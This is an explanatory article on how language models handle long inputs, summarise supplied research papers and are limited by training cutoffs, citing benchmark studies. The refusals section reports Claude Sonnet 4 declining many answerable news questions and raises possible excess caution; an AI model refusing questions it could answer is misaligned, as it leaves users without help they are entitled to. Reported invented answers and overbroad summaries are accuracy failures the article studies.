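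A good result on artificial tests does not guarantee a good one on applied tasks. With inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked third on the first group of abilities but twelfth on the applied tasks, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 ranked eighteenth on the first group and sixth on the applied tasks. Evidence is also mixed on which artificial tests are informative. In ATLAS, models that did well on the aggregation test, OOLong-Synth, usually did well on question answering too, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings). Xiao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between the same test and the average of three realistic benchmarks, but they used 11 fairly small models, so their result may not apply to larger ones.

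### When the answer is not in the documents

In most of these tests, the requested information is in the text. A March 2026 study by Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, also measured how often models invent answers when the documents contain none. It covered 35 open-weight models and a total of more than 172 billion tokens, with four randomness settings and eight runs of each configuration.

Roig's software fills a database with artificial facts and uses templates to turn them into documents. Every question therefore has a known answer, and a model cannot have learned the facts in training. Some questions concern people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer is invented. The equivalent in a literature review would be asking a model for the results of a trial that none of the supplied papers mention.

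Roig tested 26 models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Llama 3.2 1B was the only model whose accuracy did not fall. It rose from 24.8 to 28.6 per cent, but Roig considers this probable noise in a model that performed very poorly at both lengths.

Invented answers became more common in 19 of the 26 models. For Llama 3.3 70B, they rose from 42 to 54 per cent of the questions designed to provoke them. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at both lengths, but its rate also rose, from 1.3 to 3.2 per cent. At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 models that Roig tested stayed below 10 per cent, even at its best setting. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7 per cent at 32,000 tokens to about 70 per cent at 200,000.

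A model that is good at finding facts can still fail to recognise that a fact is missing. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90 per cent of questions about single documents, but it invented answers to 53 per cent of the questions that had no answer. A reader who checked a few details in its summary and found them correct would have little warning that it might have invented others.

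Roig's numbers apply to open-weight models that were at least months old when the study appeared, and the leading commercial models may do better. The longer inputs also contain more documents, so counting across all of them would be harder even if the text were no longer. This makes the results for combining documents harder to interpret, but not those for invented answers, because a question about something absent from the documents has the same correct answer however many there are.

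### Scores for newer models

Subquadratic reports that Savant averages 92.6 per cent at four million tokens on RULER, a set of 13 tests covering retrieval, chains of facts, aggregation and question answering. That is a high score at a length few models accept, but the average can hide a serious weakness. Twelve scores of 97 per cent and one of 40 would give the same result. Huang and colleagues left RULER's aggregation tests out of ATLAS because leading models already scored too well on them to be distinguished.

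Savant also scored 68 per cent on LongBench v2. The benchmark has 503 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and its texts range from 8,000 to two million words. Xiao and colleagues measured 69 per cent for Google's older Gemini 3 Pro, but only on questions with up to 128,000 tokens of text.

For AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several documents, Subquadratic gives scores for some current competitors:

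| Model | AA-LCR score |
|---|---|
| SubQ Savant | 84.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.8% |
| Gemini Hydrogen | 72.3% |

AA-LCR has only 100 questions, so the differences among the top four models' scores mean little. Its inputs average about 100,000 tokens, a fortieth of Savant's context window. The scores show that current models can reason well over a dozen papers, but not whether they can do so over a few hundred.

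ATLAS came out before Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so its percentages are for their predecessors. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 65, but this overall index does not measure how accuracy changes as the input grows. Results for an older model are a poor guide to a newer one, because a single release can make a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 25.8 per cent in ATLAS, while its successor, Opus 4.6, lost 8.5 per cent, partly because it has a larger window.

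### Why accuracy falls

One proposed cause is that attention becomes diluted in a longer text, because it is divided among more tokens and the shares must still add up to one. Suppose one relevant token scores 9 points higher than every other token, and the others all score the same. In a text of 8,000 tokens, the relevant token receives about half of the attention. In a text of a million tokens, the same lead gives it only 0.8 per cent, and it would need a lead of 13.8 points to get back to half.

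Writing on a personal blog, Zhang attributes "context rot" to this competition and cites Anthropic's description of it as "a performance gradient rather than a hard cliff". In ATLAS, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview fit this description, falling only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and a million tokens, with no sudden drop. GLM-4.7's score, however, fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000. Huang and colleagues warn that such sharp drops may occur because the text no longer fits in the window.

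Dilution would also explain why in-context learning still works in long contexts, since the number of useful examples grows with the text. But the arithmetic shows only that dilution can happen. Training can teach a model to score relevant tokens further above the rest, and its many attention heads can specialise. To show that dilution causes the errors, researchers would have to measure how a model divides its attention and link that to its wrong answers.

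*UNREAL* (Ginsburg, 2026) provides more direct evidence that distracting text does harm. Its method uses a model's own internal representations to select the relevant parts of a long input, then removes the rest before the model answers. On NoLiMa, a test whose questions share few words with the sentences that answer them, this raised accuracy at 128,000 tokens from 1.0 to 24.8 per cent. The model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the change in its input. However, removing text also shortens the input, which reduces dilution as well as distraction. The gain was smaller on another test, LV-Eval, where the score at 256,000 tokens rose from 50.0 to 54.7.

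Xiao and colleagues provide evidence that the kind of surrounding text affects retrieval. Qwen2.5-32B scored 37 per cent on their basic retrieval task but 22 per cent when the documents contained very similar labels or conflicting information. Papers on a single topic contain many such distractors. For example, fifty trials of one drug may all report a dose, a dropout rate and a change in blood pressure in nearly the same words but with different numbers.

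Models may also use long contexts poorly because their training included too few long texts. This explains failures at positions beyond the training range, but it is less certain that it explains errors within that range. Subquadratic trains Savant on sequences of several million tokens and credits this for the model's long-context ability, but the company's announcement does not compare Savant with an otherwise identical model trained on shorter sequences.

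An experiment by Xiao and colleagues suggests that the skills a model practises may matter more than the length of the training examples. They trained a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 further on about 4,000 artificial problems that exercised their chosen skills. Its average score on six long-context benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 54.0 per cent. The training inputs were at most 24,000 tokens long, while the benchmark texts went up to 128,000, so at least some of the original errors came from weak skills that shorter examples could improve.

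Reasoning before answering may help too. In ATLAS, 11 of the 15 models that generate reasoning first lost less than 25 per cent of their overall score, while the 11 models that do not lost 19.8 to 60.5 per cent. But the reasoning models also differ from the others in their training and in how much text they are allowed to generate, and Huang and colleagues did not test the same models with only the reasoning changed.

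## Summarising papers that are supplied in full

Software that summarises a supplied set of papers can put them all into one prompt, summarise them separately and merge the summaries, or take them in order while the model updates a single running summary. Since 2025, a fourth option has been to keep the papers outside the context window and let the model open parts of them as needed. All four methods lose information, but at different points.

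Take a collection of 500 papers at 8,000 tokens each. It comes to 4 million tokens, four times the usual context window.

### Reading everything at once

The software joins the papers end to end, adds the user's question and sends the whole text to the model, which answers in one pass. The model receives every paper in full, so it can compare any paper with any other. However, its accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, and the resulting errors are hard to trace. If the review leaves out a trial, there are no intermediate notes to show whether the model missed it or gave it little weight.

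A model with a million-token window would need at least five prompts for the 500 papers, because four would leave no room for instructions or an answer. Someone would then have to combine the partial reviews.

### Merging separate summaries

In the second procedure, the model summarises each paper separately. The software gathers the summaries into groups, the model merges each group into one text, and these two steps repeat until a single review remains. At 300 tokens each, summaries of the 500 papers would total 150,000 tokens. That fits into a million-token window, so one merge would be enough.

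This budget assumes the model keeps to the requested length. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open-weight models write very short summaries of 35,621 biomedical abstracts, giving the models the word count of a researcher's own summary as a guide. The researchers' summaries averaged 25 words, and those by OpenAI's gpt-oss averaged 62. A similar overrun would turn 150,000 tokens into about 370,000, which is still well within the window.

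When a model summarises 500 papers separately, it has to choose what to keep from each one without access to the other 499. A 300-token summary is less than 4 per cent of the length of an 8,000-token paper, so it may omit a detail, such as the timing of a dose, that later becomes important in light of another trial.

A smaller context window would require merging in several levels, and each extra level loses more detail. Suppose the model merges the 500 summaries into 20 topic summaries and then merges those into the review, and a detail has a 0.8 chance of surviving each merge. Its chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the original summary also had only a 0.8 chance of including the detail, the chance that it reaches the review falls to 0.51. Later steps cannot restore a lost detail because they work only from the summaries.

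The effect of these omissions depends on how many papers report the same finding. Suppose 12 of the summaries mention liver damage, and each mention independently has a 0.64 chance of reaching the review. The chance that all 12 are lost is about five in a million, so the review will almost certainly mention liver damage. But an exact count requires all 12 to reach the review, and the chance of that is only about one in 200. A finding that appears in just one summary has a 36 per cent chance of being lost. In practice the losses are unlikely to be independent, since a model that leaves out mild side effects when summarising one paper may well do so for all 12.

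Giving the model the question before it writes the first summaries should help. A model told to record any liver damage will probably leave it out less often, but a new question may require reading all 500 papers again.

*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested how well five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, extracted facts from 52 full papers in five fields under two conditions. In one, a model received all nine to 11 papers from a field together, a total of 107,000 to 176,000 tokens. In the other, it processed each paper separately and merged the results in a final call. The table gives averages for the five models. The first three rows show F1 scores, which combine the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model extracted. The last two rows show the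 percentage of answers that are exactly right.

| Task | All papers at once | One paper at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts about a study, such as its sample size | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| Linked facts about results, such as two variables and the effect size between them | 38.1 | 48.3 |
| Combined lists of methods, variables and results | 45.6 | 57.4 |
| Exact figures about study features, such as the mean sample size | 45.0 | 33.3 |
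| Exact figures about methods, variables and results | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Working on one paper at a time helped most when several facts had to stay together, probably because the model had no similar numbers from other papers to confuse with them. The opposite result for single facts comes largely from one model, MiniMax-M2.5, whose scores varied widely between runs. Without that model, the averages are about 70 and 68.

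Better lists did not lead to more accurate totals. GPT-5.4 got 12 of 20 exact figures about study features right when it read everything at once, but only four after merging. One missing or duplicated item makes a count wrong. Tan and colleagues did not let the models run code. A user can do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, which prevents calculation mistakes but does not correct errors in the extracted list.

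### Carrying a running summary forward

To produce a running summary, the model first summarises one batch of papers. The software then gives it that summary with the next batch, and the model rewrites the summary to cover both. This repeats until the whole collection is covered. Agents use the same technique, often called compaction, to shorten the record of their own work. Unlike separate summaries, a running summary lets the model process each new paper alongside an account of the earlier ones, so it can record, for example, that the ninetieth paper contradicts the third.

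Early papers go through more rewrites than late ones, so their details are more likely to be lost. With five batches of 100 papers, a detail from the first batch goes through five rounds of writing, while one from the last batch goes through only one. If each round keeps a detail with probability 0.8, the chance that it reaches the final summary is 0.33 for the first batch and 0.80 for the last. Adding one paper at a time makes the imbalance much worse. Even if each rewrite keeps 99 per cent of the details, fewer than 1 per cent of those in the first summary remain after the other 499 papers. A user who supplies papers in order of publication would therefore tend to get a review that gives too little weight to older work. Running the procedure again in reverse order would reveal some of the lost details.

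Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, object that compaction presumes some early details are safe to forget.

### Letting a model call itself

Zhang and colleagues proposed recursive language models as an alternative. The software stores the documents as a variable in a programming environment and tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to access it. The model then works in a loop:

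1. It writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces or prints a short extract.
2. The code can also send a piece to a language model with a question about it, and can do this for hundreds of pieces in a row.
3. The environment stores the replies, and only a shortened version of what the code prints goes back into the main model's context window.
4. The model writes more code or sets a final answer, which ends the loop.

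For the question about liver damage, the code could send each of the 500 papers to a separate call, store the short replies and count the yes answers. No call would need to handle much more than 8,000 tokens. The original papers also remain available, so the model can go back for a detail it missed at first, which it normally can't do with merging or a running summary.

Information can still go missing in several places. The model may miss a passage if its search terms do not match the wording. A separate call returns only its answer to the main computation (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026), so anything else it found in the paper is lost unless another call retrieves it. The software also limits printed output, to 20,000 characters (roughly 5,000 tokens) in the set-up that *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes.

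Zhang and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require evidence from several documents. Each of their 150 questions came with 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 or Qwen3-Coder could accept.

| Procedure | GPT-5, correct answers | Qwen3-Coder 480B, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading everything at once | 0% (too long) | 0% (too long) |
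| Running summary | 70.5% | 38.0% |
| Text stored outside, no calls to other models | 88.0% | 46.0% |
| Text stored outside, one level of calls | 91.3% | 44.7% |

The 21-point gap between GPT-5's running summary and its recursive version overstates the difference between the methods. To save money, Zhang and colleagues had the much smaller GPT-5-nano write the running summaries, while the recursive version used the stronger GPT-5-mini for its calls. They made no such substitution for Qwen3-Coder, and its gap was only seven points.

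Most of the improvement on this test came from storing the text outside the context window. The extra calls mattered more on OOLONG, where the model has to classify nearly every entry in a text of 131,000 tokens and combine the results. GPT-5 scored 44 when it read the text directly, 36 with the text stored outside the window, and 56 with both stored text and extra calls. A review that must cover every paper is more like OOLONG than BrowseComp-Plus.

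The average BrowseComp-Plus question cost $0.99 with GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 to read all the documents once, so the typical run must have left some of the text unread. A review that has to cover all 500 papers could not save money this way.

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) that recursion is not the main source of the gains. GPT-5 did better without extra calls on two of three benchmarks, the exception being OOLONG. They also report that recursion often did worse than direct reading when the text fitted in the window, and that it was less effective on tasks that need broad understanding than on search tasks. Qwen3-Coder's BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 37 to 60 per cent when they ran eight attempts and chose among them using the model's agreement with itself, its stated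 confidence and the length of its reasoning.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), Wang reports worse results with two other models. Kimi K2 scored 87 on OOLONG when it read the text directly, 60 with one level of calls and 55 with two. In one case, DeepSeek v3.2 had to find an invented "magic number" in the documents, but with two levels of calls it instead returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126) from its learned knowledge.

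Wang used only 20 questions per condition and ran each once, so the exact figures are unreliable. More levels of calls can also improve results. On a harder version of OOLONG that requires comparing pairs of entries, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5's score rose from 58 with one level to 76 with three. Qwen3-Coder tended to get worse with more levels, which they attribute to frequent errors in the code it wrote. Models released since then may write this code more reliably.

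### Do longer contexts produce better reviews?

The tests so far have short answers that a program can mark. Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026), in *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, instead had experts grade whole literature reviews. They posted the study in August 2026 but used a 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each of ten questions about AI in education, they collected the top 100 papers from the search engine Semantic Scholar and the top 50 from the preprint server arXiv. The model then wrote one review with a long context and another with a short one. It wrote the short-context review in three rounds so that the two would be about the same length.

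Two experts graded the reviews on 15 criteria worth five points each, for a maximum of 75. The long-context reviews averaged 56.9 and the short-context ones 55.4. Long-context reviews cited more relevant work, but they were more repetitive and more often listed one study after another without comparing them.

Ten pairs are too few to show that the 1.5-point difference is real. The long-context version won five times, lost four times and tied once. The whole difference comes from two questions, on which it led by eight and seven points. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference runs from about −1.6 to 4.6 points. With scores this variable, a study would need around 65 pairs to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points.

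Each pair also had only one rater. The first rater scored the long-context reviews an average of 3.0 points higher, while the second gave both kinds the same average score. The raters graded different questions, so this difference could come from their tastes or from the questions. Chaudhry and colleagues found substantial agreement between the raters, but they checked only a tenth of the material.

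The grading scheme also gives little weight to accuracy. A review whose content is 80 per cent accurate scores only two points less than a perfectly accurate one, and spelling and punctuation count for as much as accuracy. Chaudhry works for ResearchPal, which sells software for literature reviews, although that gives no obvious reason to favour either version.

### Agreement with systematic reviews

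A systematic review answers a narrow question by collecting all the relevant studies and weighing their quality under fixed rules. Its expert conclusion can then be compared with a model's. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a benchmark built from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews of medical treatments. For each of the benchmark's 284 questions, a model must answer that an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another, that the effect is uncertain, or that the data are insufficient.

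Each model received the studies behind a review's conclusion, so it did not have to find them. The benchmark has full text for 114 of its 329 studies and abstracts for the rest. The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched 62.4 per cent of the conclusions, and GPT-4.1 matched 60.4 per cent.

Length explains some of the failures, but mainly in smaller models. Polzak and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by the combined length of the studies supplied with each one. Accuracy fell in the longest groups except among models with more than 100 billion weights. The longest group began at only 15,000 tokens, about two papers. Some of the weaker models had context windows of 8,000 or 16,000 tokens, and when the studies did not fit, the software gave the model one chunk of text at a time and had it revise its answer after each. Part of these models' drop in accuracy may therefore come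 from that procedure, which has the same weakness as a running summary.

DeepSeek R1, one of the strongest models, did 4.8 percentage points better with full texts than with only abstracts. HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, a weaker model built for medicine, has a small context window and did 24.8 points better with only abstracts.

Summarising each study first did not reliably help either. In a second experiment, models recorded each study's design, population, strength of evidence and findings, then answered from these notes. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's performance dropped by nearly 20 per cent. The notes may have left out details needed to answer, but the instructions also changed, which could also have caused the drop.

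For the strongest models, judging evidence seems to be a bigger problem than length. GPT-4.1 had a million-token window, and most questions needed fewer than 15,000 tokens. All the models did badly when the correct answer was that the effect is uncertain. One question compared daily Covid testing with self-isolation for school contacts. Cochrane reviewers judged the only trial inconclusive, partly because many staff test results were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full text but answered "no difference". It also relied on symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

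DeepSeek V3 matched 92 per cent of conclusions when every study individually supported the review's answer, but only 41 per cent when none did. This suggests that it tends to repeat what studies report without questioning it. However, Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each study supported, so the comparison is partly circular. Some mismatches are also debatable, because choosing between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" can be a matter of judgement.

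### Conclusions broader than the evidence

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and found errors that neither context limits nor fixed training knowledge explains. Most of the originals were abstracts, which are short enough to fit in the context window, and the prompt contained the facts the models needed.

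A summary can broaden a paper's claims by turning a finding about particular participants into one about a whole category, a past result into a present-tense fact, or a description into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for this group, omitting the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

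Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts contained one, first with a simple request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

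Subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already broad leaves an excess of 26 to 73 percentage points for the first three models across the prompts tested. Asking for accuracy made all three worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, but they did not test this.

Human experts summarising medical research did much better. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise new studies for doctors, on 100 full articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. Broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common, because odds ratios exaggerate differences when an outcome is frequent. In the table above, for example, the 65 ChatGPT-4o summaries with broad conclusions are about three times the 20 original texts with them, but the odds ratio is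 more than seven. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

The study measured wording, and a broader claim may still be true. After many consistent trials, it may be reasonable to write that a drug "lowers" blood pressure instead of "lowered" it. The present tense is riskier in a summary of one trial, because readers expect to learn what that trial found.

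Reusing the original wording does not prevent the problem. Lyu and Ke found that their models reused more of an abstract's words than researchers did, but a summary can copy most of a sentence and still omit "over 26 weeks". Peters and Chin-Yee tested only models from March 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones. A reader can check any summary for this error by comparing its main claim with the abstract's conclusion, especially on who took part, how long the study lasted and what the treatment was compared with.

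## What a training cutoff leaves out

When a user supplies no papers, a model has only its training to rely on, so the prompt cannot fill gaps in its knowledge or correct outdated findings. This knowledge usually becomes patchy well before the declared training cutoff, so a model may miss even a trial published months before that date. The date up to which it reliably knows a subject is its effective cutoff for that subject, which has to be determined by testing.

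### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

Each piece of training text changes a model's weights only slightly, so a model learns a fact better when many documents repeat it. At first, the only documents about a new paper may be the paper itself, its abstract in a database and a press release. Citations, reviews and textbook chapters follow over several years. Suppose there are three documents about a paper when it comes out and one more each month. The training data would then contain 39 documents about a paper published three years before the cutoff, but only five about one published two months before it. The model is much less likely to recall the newer paper, even though both predate the cutoff.

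Training data also contains outdated text. Much of it comes from crawls, which are automated collections of web pages, and a page collected in 2023 may have been out of date since 2016. When a medical society revises a guideline, the previous version remains in hospital leaflets, student notes and archived copies. A model may then repeat the old recommendation even though its training data also included the new one.

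Some web pages are wrong from the start because nobody noticed the relevant paper. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks Paul Erdős's problems. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the site, but some had been solved years earlier, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). A model trained on a 2023 copy of the site would have learned that all 111 were open, including those already solved.

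### Dating a model by its predictions

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and a way to measure it. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. Their measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

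Here N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is lower for text that resembles the training data, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Pythia, an early open model, had its lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia snapshot in its training data. RedPajama's training data included a snapshot from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's data and found that more than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. The software used to remove duplicates had missed many old copies that differed only in details such as citation numbers. Pythia's developers had avoided this problem by including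 their snapshot three times, which outweighed the older copies.

For *New York Times* articles, by contrast, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, just when the tested models' crawl data ended. A newspaper article comes out once and seldom changes, so the training data contains few old versions of it. Research papers are similar, whereas treatment guidelines and online textbooks are more like Wikipedia. A model trained on reports of a recent trial could therefore still recommend the treatment that the trial discredited.

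This method is now mainly of historical interest. It needs the probability of every token in a text, which most commercial providers do not release, and it often gives a date far from the end of the training data. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found an average gap of 2.71 years across 13 models. They got closer with a grammar test, which was off by an average of 0.85 years. They gave each model the words "In [year] there", varying the year, and looked for the first year in which verbs such as "is" and "will" became more likely than "was".

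The grammar test is a better guide than perplexity to when training data ends. RedPajama's data ran to June 2023, so the perplexity result of mid-2019 is a poor estimate of its training cutoff. But it may still be a good estimate of how old the model's knowledge of Wikipedia's subjects is, which matters more to someone asking about those subjects.

van Adrichem and colleagues also tried telling models that it was a different year. The models then gave that year when asked for the date 94.6 per cent of the time, but their choice of verbs shifted to match it only 1.7 per cent of the time. Adding today's date to a prompt may help a model notice that its knowledge is old, but it does not supply any of the missing findings.

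### Finding the drop with dated questions

A test that works on commercial models has to rely on their answers. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. One question was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They chose events that nobody could have predicted and instructed each model to write "I don't know" if it could not answer. Another language model, DeepSeek V3, scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 500 questions.

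Pęzik and colleagues then put each model's scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to find where the average changed abruptly. In its usual form, PELT divides the scores into segments so as to minimise this total:

total = Σ (score − average of its segment)² + penalty × number of breaks

Suppose 100 questions average 1.2 in the first half and 0.2 in the second. Splitting them in the middle reduces the squared error by 25, so the algorithm adds a break if the penalty is below 25. If the second half had averaged 1.0, the split would reduce the error by only 1, and the algorithm would probably treat the difference as noise.

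The table compares the dates of these breaks with the developers' cutoffs, as listed by Pęzik and colleagues. The last column shows how often each model declined to answer questions about events after its final break.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Breaks found | Declined after last break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | December 2024 | 58% |
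| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

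For GPT-4o and Grok 3, the declared cutoff is a good guide to what the model knows about the news. But GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before its declared cutoff, so a user who relied on the declared date would overestimate what the model knows about those ten months. Model size also seems to matter. The small version of Gemma 3 has the same declared cutoff as the large one, but its scores dropped four months earlier.

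Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of later text.

The other results make an explanation specific to one company hard to accept. At least eleven models from nine developers, including Meta, Mistral, Amazon and Moonshot, have their first break in the same eight days, February 19 to 26, 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a training phase then. The questions may have become more obscure at that point, or a source of web text that all these developers use may have begun to provide less text. Neither explanation is complete, because GPT-4o and Grok 3 show no break then.

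### Refusals and the limits of news questions

A model gets no credit for declining to answer, so a low score can reflect caution as well as ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7 per cent of questions in the first period and 46.8 per cent in the second. If each refusal scored zero, the questions it did answer averaged 1.25 ÷ 0.713 = 1.75 in the first period and 0.93 ÷ 0.532 = 1.75 in the second. Its answers were just as good after February 2023, so the drop in its overall score comes entirely from extra refusals. The scores do not show whether the model knew less and correctly held back, or whether its training made it too cautious about recent events.

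The same calculation gives a different result for GPT-OSS-120B, whose average on the questions it answered fell from about 0.77 to 0.28. Most of its answers about later events were therefore wrong.

Testing a model is a more reliable way to find its cutoff than asking it. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the date at which its scores fell, and Grok 4 gave a date in late 2023 although it answered questions about most of 2024 well. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model states comes mainly from the later stage of training, when it learns to follow instructions, rather than from the bulk of its training text.

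LLMLagBench probably makes models look more up to date than they would be on scientific questions. Its questions are based on news stories, each covered by an average of ten outlets, usually within a day. Few papers get that much attention in their first year. A model's effective cutoff could match its declared cutoff for world news but be a year or two earlier for, say, soil microbiology, though neither Cheng and colleagues nor Pęzik and colleagues tested research papers.

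Researchers can run a small version of the test for their own specialty. They write several questions about findings from each quarter of the past three years, turn off web search, and look for the quarter in which the model's answers get worse. The questions should have answers that are hard to guess, such as the size of an effect, because asking whether a drug worked gives the model a 50 per cent chance of being right by luck.

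### Do later cutoffs improve medical answers?

In *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, Cacioli, Arya and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's training cutoff affects its accuracy in medicine. They wrote 363 questions based on two versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guidelines on treating COVID-19 and put them to OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, whose cutoffs came before the newer version, scored 76 and 35 per cent. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which have later cutoffs, both scored above 90 per cent.

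Newer training data may not be the reason for the better scores, because GPT-4o is also a more capable model than GPT-3.5 Turbo and would probably do better even on a medical exam that had not changed in twenty years. The two older models show how much capability matters. Neither could have learned the newer guidelines in training, yet their scores differ by 41 percentage points, far more than the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score also implies that a model could answer about three-quarters of the questions without having seen the newer guidelines.

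A fairer test would score recommendations that changed between the two versions separately from those that stayed the same. Suppose an older model scores 80 per cent on the unchanged recommendations and 60 per cent on the changed ones, while a newer model scores 92 and 90. The 12-point gain on the unchanged recommendations suggests that general ability would account for about 12 points of the 30-point gain on the changed ones. The remaining 18 points would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of newer training data.

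Cutoffs must have some effect, but the scores from Cacioli and colleagues do not show how large it is. Pasting in the new guidelines would not always solve the problem either, because models sometimes reject newer information in favour of what they learned in training, as *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) notes.

### A survey of open problems

The effect of a cutoff is easier to isolate in mathematics, because a problem is open until someone solves it, and the solution has a date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026.

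If a user in December asked GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff is April 30, 2026, for a closed-book survey of open problems, it could list dozens of solved problems as open, even if it perfectly remembered everything up to its cutoff. Anthropic's models with a cutoff of June 2026 could know about only the earliest of these solutions. A seven-month lag is not unusual, and in a field that settled two such problems a year, it would cause about one error. How much a cutoff harms a summary therefore depends on both its date and how fast the field is changing.

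A summary that relies only on training data from before September 8, 2026 would be out of date on the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on that date, announced a proof that it can. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a shrinking vortex spins ever faster while its energy stays finite. An unreleased OpenAI model found the argument, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning it into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify.

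GPT-6 Astra helped verify a proof that was only ever in its context window. In a new conversation with search turned off, the model would still describe the problem as open.

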